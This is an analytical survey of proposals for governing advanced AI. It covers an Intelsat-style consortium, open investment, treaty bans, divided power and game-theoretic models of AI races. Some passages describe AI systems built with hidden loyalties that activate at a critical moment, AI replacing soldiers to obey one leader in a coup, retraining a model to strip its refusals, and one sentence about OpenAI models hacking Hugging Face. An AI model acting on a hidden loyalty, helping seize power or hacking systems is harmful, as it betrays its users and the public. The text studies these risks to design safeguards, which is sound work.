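Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began with 60.1% of the votes under an interim agreement signed in 1964. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the additional share required for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could therefore delay such a decision but not block it forever, though in practice most votes were unanimous.

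Forethought's 2026 plan adapts this system to AGI. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

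Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the second condition, that five other founders also agree, would then stop it from making major decisions on its own. Forethought includes this condition in the summary of its plan but leaves it out of the draft treaty. It acknowledges in the note that many of the details are probably wrong.

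A project this powerful would be a prize worth capturing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Whoever controlled its board would decide what the AI obeyed. The consortium plan offers several protections against a takeover by one member:

- Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States.
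- Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.
- Voting shares would not rise with population, because AI could let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens.
- The AI's instructions would forbid loyalty to any one country or person.

The split keys would protect a stored model well, if engineers can make them work. They help less once the founders have agreed to run the model, because the host might then copy it. Forethought acknowledges that fixed vote shares could also become very unfair as populations change.

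The treaty would also have a fixed mandate, requiring members to negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat gives some reason for hope. Its permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended an American company's control of management. But the United States had expected its technological lead to shrink, so it gave up power it thought it would lose anyway. A leader in recursive self-improvement might expect its power to grow, and Forethought concedes that the United States would then be less willing to give up power.

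#### Open global investment

Bostrom's design would use ordinary company law. In one version, a single American corporation develops AGI and sells shares worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The American government could still halt unsafe work, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. He prefers this to a new institution because property law is familiar and well tested, and because rich and powerful people everywhere would have a reason to defend their investment.

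Foreign governments could also hold keys. The company's data centres would run only while enough key-holders kept sending a signal. If there were nine key-holders and at least four had to signal, any six governments could stop the project by staying silent, but five could not. This would give them a collective veto without letting any one government sabotage the work.

Bostrom argues that share ownership would spread influence more evenly than an American national project, which would leave out about 96% of humanity. How evenly influence is spread depends heavily on the voting rules. As an illustration, he suggests that some shares might carry one vote and others 1,000. If founders owned 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else owned one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed, but existing owners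 would have to agree.

The two camps also disagree about whether a company should hold so much power. Forethought prefers governments because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board once the AI was strong enough. Bostrom replies that secret government projects can escape democratic control too. Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project until he became president. Under open investment, the company and the host government could restrain each other, but only while the government remained strong enough to enforce its laws against the company.

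#### A treaty ban

To become a single authority, any of these projects would also need a rule against competitors. The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat in 1971, and Bostrom notes that a joint AI laboratory would not stop countries or companies from running their own projects. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, forbids members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the consortium's approval. Inspectors would also have to verify that an approved model was not becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research.

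Supporters of a ban, such as the Future of Life Institute, would keep the rule but drop the project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft agreement in 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the size of training runs, track advanced chips and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, until developers could proceed safely.

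A ban's main advantage over a joint project is that it would create no all-powerful system for anyone to capture, but it would be harder to maintain for a long time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a fixed computing limit and still train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start. The limit would have to keep falling, or the treaty would have to stop research into better algorithms, which needs far less equipment and is easier to hide. A ban would also delay whatever good the technology could do. Bostrom thinks halting all technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, but he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research.

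### Trusting an authority before it exists

States would have to give up their own projects before they knew how the new authority would behave. China would have the most reason to hesitate. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group, because it assumes the United States would refuse to admit it, but invites it to join later. Even if China bought every share on offer, it would hold only 23%, less than the one-third needed to block a major decision. Until it joined, it would have to stop training its most advanced models or be cut off from trade in AI.

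In return, countries that complied would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Fearon's commitment problem applies to that promise. A key to the data centres would protect China better than the promise, because China could use it without relying on American goodwill. The key would work only as long as the United States had no secret data centre, so China would still need inspections.

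America's allies have more to bargain with now than when Intelsat was created. The United States could have built the satellites without them, but for AI it depends on the Dutch company ASML for chip-making machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for chips. The allies could refuse to supply an American project in which they had no say, though the threat would weaken once the United States owned enough chips to finish the work.

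Time could be the greatest obstacle. Friendly countries with few alternatives took two years to negotiate Intelsat's interim agreement, which covered a technology far less dangerous than AGI. A treaty that included China would probably take longer, and AI research might be moving quickly by the time governments took the danger seriously. Bostrom points out that open investment could begin immediately, because several AI developers already sell shares to the public. Nobody would have to close a rival project first, but the race would continue until somebody did.

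## The case for keeping power divided

Opponents of a single authority want several parties to hold advanced AI because they fear rivalry less than a ruler whom nobody could remove. Much of their case concerns rulers' need for other people to carry out their orders. This need limits rulers' power, though constitutions rarely mention it, and AI could end it.

### Rulers who no longer need helpers

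A president who wanted to ignore an election would need soldiers to control the streets, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the power stations going, and any of them might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

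An official's refusal to carry out an order can alarm the public even if it does not stop the order. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The next official in line dismissed him, but the departures alarmed the public, and Congress soon began an impeachment inquiry.

Suppose a seizure of power needs the help of 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. If AI did the work of 15 of them, the chance would rise to about 59%, and if it did the work of all 20, nobody would be left to refuse. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal may set off many more, or everyone may give in once the plot looks certain to succeed.

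The same check operates inside companies. *Liberty by Design*, a book on AI and concentrated power, says automation would remove several safeguards, including employees who refuse orders or report wrongdoing. It argues that new laws alone could not control a government equipped with superintelligence, and that overseers would need their own AI to enforce them. In the kind of intelligence explosion that Tom Davidson of Forethought describes in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an army could replace most of its soldiers with AI before the legislature had decided whether to allow it.

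### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy.

The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one leader. This requires no deception, since each replacement could look like an ordinary way to save money or protect troops. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to require official AI systems to obey the law rather than whoever is in charge. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that nobody could turn all of it against the constitution at once.

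Some developers have begun training their models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, discusses Anthropic's rule that Claude should refuse even if Anthropic itself asks. The essay gives the rule serious consideration but argues that a company's ethics are unlikely to survive commercial pressure. A developer can also retrain a model to comply, which a general cannot do to a soldier, so the refusal is only as reliable as the controls on who may change the model.

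A second possibility is that the head of an AI company might build systems with a hidden loyalty, which seem to serve their customers but would act in his interest at a critical moment. Recursive self-improvement makes this more worrying, because a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the successors it helped to build. The remedies are independent audits, strict security around training, and openness about how a model should behave. Rival developers would help because they have the skill to notice a problem and a reason to report it.

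The last route is exclusive access. A few people at a company or in government might keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers or persuade the public. This could work even if the systems weren't loyal to anyone, as long as nobody else had anything comparable. A fast research loop would widen the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to share their most capable systems with several other parties, and to restrict and monitor what their own senior staff can do with them.

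Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the analysis assumes AI that is more broadly capable than people. It identifies possible dangers but does not show how likely they are. Its remedies also require cooperation from some of the people they would restrain.

### Constitutions for very powerful machines

The idea of restraining power by dividing it is much older than AI. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could check one another. The essay says constitutions work by deterring abuses of power.

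Later events in Rome show the limits of dividing offices. In 88 BC the consul Sulla marched on the city with his army. According to the ancient historian Appian, all but one of his senior officers deserted him, but the soldiers followed. Rome still had its assemblies and senate, but the soldiers were loyal to their general. A modern state would be in a similar position if its courts and legislature kept their formal powers while AI systems loyal to one person did the work of the army.

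Deudney and Singh (2024) apply this tradition to superintelligence in *Bounding Power ~∞*, an essay in Isonomia Quarterly. They draw on republican thought, which here means the study of how to prevent domination (unrelated to the American party). Deudney set out the underlying theory in *Bounding Power* (2007), arguing that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains armed rivals, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. A republican order tries to avoid both by having its members restrain one another. Deudney's best-known example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states belonged to a union but kept their own militias, so the central government had no monopoly on force.

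Mutual restraint over AI would have to work at two levels. Inside a country, no president, agency or company could use the most capable systems without others' consent. Between countries, each state would accept limits and inspections in return for the same from its rivals. This arrangement differs from a singleton because no member could overrule all the others, and from a race because binding limits would apply to every member.

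The American example also shows how mutual restraint can fail. The union broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, and for decades before that, states had used the powers left to them to protect slavery. Supporters of divided power can reply that a single ruler might have protected slavery too, and for longer. But anyone who gives several parties a veto over AI has to expect some of them to use it badly.

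*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a much harsher check between states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This requires little trust, but it restrains countries by threatening them with attack, so it leaves them closer to Deudney's anarchy than to his republic.

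Governments can also divide power over AI among their own departments. *Locked Down*, an essay on AI and national security, accepts that some security limits on frontier AI are justified but warns that they could put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees. It proposes dividing the work between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the dispute between Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a strong central government, and Thomas Jefferson, who feared one. The American constitution addressed both concerns through separated powers, federalism and individual rights.

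All these proposals assume that overseers can understand what they are checking. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, checks that look independent could fail together. A court, a legislature and an auditor might all approve the same dangerous plan because none could find its flaw. Rival AI systems could help by examining one another's work, but would add little if they missed the same flaws, which is likely if their developers used similar data and methods.

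### One Western project or several

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare keeping several Western AGI projects with combining them into one. Their best guess is that combining them would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they say this is very uncertain.

A single project would face less race pressure because it would have no Western competitor to beat. Hadshar and Davidson think the reduction might be modest, because teams within the project could still race one another and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition can also encourage safety, since companies may examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

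Merging Western AI projects could either help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling their computing power might increase the West's lead and give it more time to pause. But China might respond by combining its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The merged Western project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if its supporters had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it politically difficult to pause just when a pause was most valuable.

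Combining AI projects into one could improve security, because thieves would have fewer targets and the government could give the project its best protection. But a single project would be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might start earlier. If it grew larger than the separate projects would have been combined, it would also have more employees and buildings to protect. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that combining the projects would help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

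They are more confident that a single project would worsen the concentration of power. It would remove the competitors best able to expose misconduct or detect a hidden loyalty. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, because no rival would be selling similar ones. It would probably also work more closely with the president, who can give only limited attention to each of several companies.

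Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, a central project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that the project's leaders could reverse this policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

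Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for even a small improvement in safety. They also admit that they could be wrong about whether regulation would slow Western companies, or whether those companies could keep their models secure.

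They do not think a single AGI project is inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Recursive self-improvement could still put one of them far ahead, so they suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model that took at most a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. Effective computing counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Rivals could stay about a year behind if the leader's effective computing grew tenfold a year, and six months behind if it grew a hundredfold, so the rule would become stricter as the race sped up. The sales would also give thieves more places to look for powerful models.

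Hadshar and Davidson think that how well either arrangement is done matters more than which one is chosen. Two of their suggestions fall in between. A central project could do only safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then share models slightly behind the best with several companies. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

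### Spreading the technology widely

Others would go much further and let almost everyone use powerful AI. The best-known argument for this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and think people can keep control of that power even as capability increases.

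"AI as Normal Technology" opposes policies that try to keep AI in a few hands. Such policies are hard to enforce, reduce competition and leave society dependent on a small number of providers, any of which could fail. The paper instead favors resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents wherever they come from. For example, a request for a persuasive email usually looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whichever model wrote the message.

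Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a related argument in July 2024 for models whose weights anyone can download. He wrote that if AI is widely available, governments and large companies can use it to defend themselves against smaller malicious groups. He also thought adversaries would steal closed models anyway. Meta had a commercial interest in this position because it did not depend on selling access to its models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

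Open models would help guard against the third route to a coup by making it harder for one group to keep a capability to itself. But they do not give everyone equal power, because a company with 100,000 chips can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model as a university with 100. If those copies do research, the company will still pull ahead.

The main objection is misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Building resilience also takes time. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, and hospitals need a year to repair the software flaws the best models can find, attackers using open models have six months to exploit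 those flaws.

Recursive self-improvement is an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They could reply that METR found faster progress on well-defined tasks, which does not mean hospitals or armies are adopting AI any faster. But a group with exclusive access to a self-improving AI would not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. And if developers openly released a model that could automate AI research, anyone with enough chips could start the process.

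In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Allison Stanger proposes a compromise in which many independent parties hold power, but unverified strangers are not given systems that can help make a pathogen. She also rejects the argument that competition with China requires secrecy and central control. China is already organised for central control, she argues, and cannot copy a pluralist system without weakening its rulers. This is a good reason to think pluralism suits democracies, but it would be less persuasive if a brief technical lead could decide the contest, because the benefits of an open society might take longer to appear.

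Supporters of wide access also suspect that calls to slow down protect the companies already in front. The suspicion is reasonable for some policies. If safety tests cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. A licensing rule that required such tests could therefore keep small rivals out even if nobody intended it to. A pause on the most capable models would instead stop the leader first and let others catch up. It would protect the leader only if the leader could keep improving its systems in private, or if the rules also made it harder for others to reach the limit.

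### A few holders, each able to check the others

Critics object that, however power is divided, each additional holder is another competitor in the race and another possible source of an accident. Supporters of a middle course reply that three or four holders who can inspect and restrain one another differ from both a monopoly and a world in which anyone can download the best model.

A simple calculation shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to rule, and a separate 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through accident or misuse. A seizure of power succeeds only if the would-be ruler's side controls a majority of the holders, but a single holder can cause a catastrophe.

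| Number of holders | Chance of a successful seizure of power | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 92% |

With these invented figures, three holders are better than one if a permanent seizure of power would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as a catastrophe. Going from three to five is worthwhile only if a seizure would be about 14 times as bad, because three holders already remove most of the danger. The calculation assumes that holders fail independently and that their number does not affect how careful each one is. It also leaves out the chance that the other holders could contain an accident before it became a catastrophe, which would favour dividing power.

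Dividing power works only if each holder can see what the others are doing and the others can stop any holder that breaks the rules. But competing companies normally try to keep their work hidden from each other. Stopping a rule-breaker requires that no holder be too far ahead, which a fast research loop would make harder to ensure.

Those who hold the divided power might also agree to rule together. Three AI companies run by people with similar interests could divide the benefits among themselves and leave everyone else with no more protection than under a monopoly. A legislature, a court and a foreign government would find such a bargain harder to make, because they answer to different people. But they could restrain the companies only if they had their own access to the most capable systems and enough technical staff to use them.

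## Do fewer competitors make the race safer?

The comparison of one, three, five and fifty holders of advanced AI assumed that the number of holders would not affect how careful each one was. Formal models instead let competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. In most of these models, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous, though in a few cases it makes the race safer. Results are more divided on whether the race is safer when competitors know how far their rivals have got.

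### Teams that trade safety for speed

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

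A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ *μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

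*s = μ ÷ (e × n)*

If the result is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams are completely safe, while five teams each choose a safety of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. A team in a crowded race has less reason to be careful because it probably wouldn't win if it were.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, its safety becomes *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

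| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

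Extra teams can also make the race safer, but only if each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. When *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps, and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations. They also recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. Institutions could matter most in reducing enmity. If rivals believed that a winner would share the benefits and leave them alone, enmity would fall without anyone merging. In the table, halving enmity among five teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20% if nobody knows any capabilities, but only from 67% to about 45% if they do.

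### Races between states

The best score always wins in that model, so a tiny advantage settles everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. The chance that a state wins depends on how far its score exceeds its rival's and on the "decisiveness" of the race, *m*:

*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))*

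Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In their main example, making both states' capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when *m*, which measures decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. Openness can lead both states to relax if they learn they are far apart, or to hurry if they learn they are nearly level. The second effect is stronger when a small lead is almost certain to win.

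They illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. Better information would have helped, because when the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In 1957, by contrast, information intensified a race. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift. South Africa avoided setting off a race with its rivals by hiding its nuclear weapons programme.

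These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. They also show how much countries hurried, not how much safety they gave up. The history of the atomic bomb is closer to the trade-off in the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work. American spending rose sharply, and the United States eventually went ahead with the first test even though calculations of whether it could ignite the atmosphere had not fully reassured Edward Teller and some of his colleagues.

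Recursive self-improvement could make an AI race more decisive, since a small early lead might grow. If so, in this model, publishing each side's capabilities would become more dangerous at about the time when outsiders most wanted to see them.

The model also covers races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running dangerous tests before the race is over. Each state then suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness. If both states contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, each can choose 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. AI is probably closer to this kind of race than to one in which only the winner is dangerous, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face before anyone had won.

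### The same resources split among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between getting to AGI sooner and making it safer. They find that splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed across the industry, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

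Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose five equal firms are racing to build AGI and, whoever wins, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. The winner's expected payoff is therefore 60 − 80, or −20. A firm that stays in the race has a one in five chance of winning, so it can expect 12 − 80, or −68. If it leaves and the others carry on with the same risk, it can expect −80. Every firm therefore stays, although each would get 0 if they all stopped.

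The result depends on how much one firm's departure would reduce the danger. If leaving cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to less than 34%, the firm would do better to leave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a separate model around the cancellation in this example. Investment theory normally recommends waiting when a mistake would be very harmful and irreversible. But if the same catastrophe follows whoever makes the mistake, the harm appears on both sides of each rival's calculation and cancels out, however large it is.

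This seems to contradict the two-player models described earlier, in which a bad enough catastrophe made restraint the better choice. In those models, a state could reduce the danger by holding back, at least if its rival did too. One firm among many has much less influence over the total danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues draw several conclusions for policy:

- **Mergers** can improve matters in some circumstances, because fewer firms spend a smaller share of their resources on speed.
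- **Resource limits** can help or harm. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, more computing power may make AGI safer because each firm can afford both speed and safety. Restricting chips could then increase the danger.
- **Commitment devices** work if they are convincing. When one firm binds itself to a slower and safer path, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.
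- **A cautious public project** could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

Dziuda suggests combining the first two by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may call for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone relieves it of the pressure to keep up.

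### What one firm's restraint can achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about one firm acting alone. In Gan's model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Their finishing order affects who wins a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each laboratory therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

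The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for all three, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Requiring each laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

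The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed, so the model is not evidence that real laboratories would race so fast. A takeoff of 69 months implies, under the model's formula for arrival dates, that only about 0.06% of computing power goes to capability research, compared with 50% in the race. The common rule is therefore close to a complete halt, during which the laboratories keep buying chips and learning about safety.

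The comparison between policies is more useful, although it depends on the same assumptions. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Removing the contest for the prize helps much more. If it is removed before the other cause of the race, the gap in risk between the race and the common rule shrinks by over 90%, or by 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Averaging over the two possible orders of removal lowers these figures to 65% and 44%, respectively.

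In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, as long as the total danger at a given research share stays the same. If every new laboratory adds its own danger, the laboratories may each do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Yet a large number of laboratories would be harmless if all of them published every finding immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added because its discoveries would move everyone forward. They would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, open releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read them too. Supporters of open AI could still conclude that the chance to pull ahead does more damage than the number of competitors.

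### When firms can respond to each other

A real developer can change speed after seeing what its rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of all its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. If the leader pauses while above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

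A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability increases, with *α* larger than *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, advancing along the threshold at speed *g*, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*).

The simplest case has a constant hazard, *λ*, everywhere above the threshold. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the value of each path per unit of current profit is:

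*joint pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))*

*joint racing = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)*

Racing raises the growth rate of profits by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) but adds a hazard of disaster *λ*, so joint pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.4, this requires a hazard of at least 0.2. With time measured in years, that is about an 18% chance of disaster in each year spent above the threshold.

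This calculation only compares the value of two outcomes. It doesn't prove that the firms will reach the better one, because neither controls the other's speed. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which no firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. They first consider strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold:

| Hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
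|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race; they cannot pace together permanently |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pace; racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of values. A firm that races alone from a tie becomes the leader and sets the level of danger itself, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. If the firms earn more when both race than when both pace, either can therefore gain by racing alone.

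The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more when it holds back alone. When both firms hold back, each avoids the damage that the other's progress would have done, so each firm's loss depends on *α* − *β*. A firm that holds back alone loses the full *α* because its rival's progress continues. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.6, the upper cutoff is 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the firms could end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so expectations matter more when each firm's progress does more damage to the other.

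A very small incentive can keep a race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both competitors keep racing even though a leader that slowed down while its rival raced would end up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader also gives up its lead. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits for it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the United States would have to let China catch up before the two could pace together. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to keep the American lead, so they would probably reject this kind of agreement even if it were stable.

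Delay can make pacing impossible, because an agreement that two firms would accept now might be worthless to them a few months later. Suppose that both firms are already above the threshold, using the same numbers with a hazard of 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.6. If they are less than about three months of full-speed work above it, they would rather wait up to six months for safety to catch up. If they are further ahead than that, they race on, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

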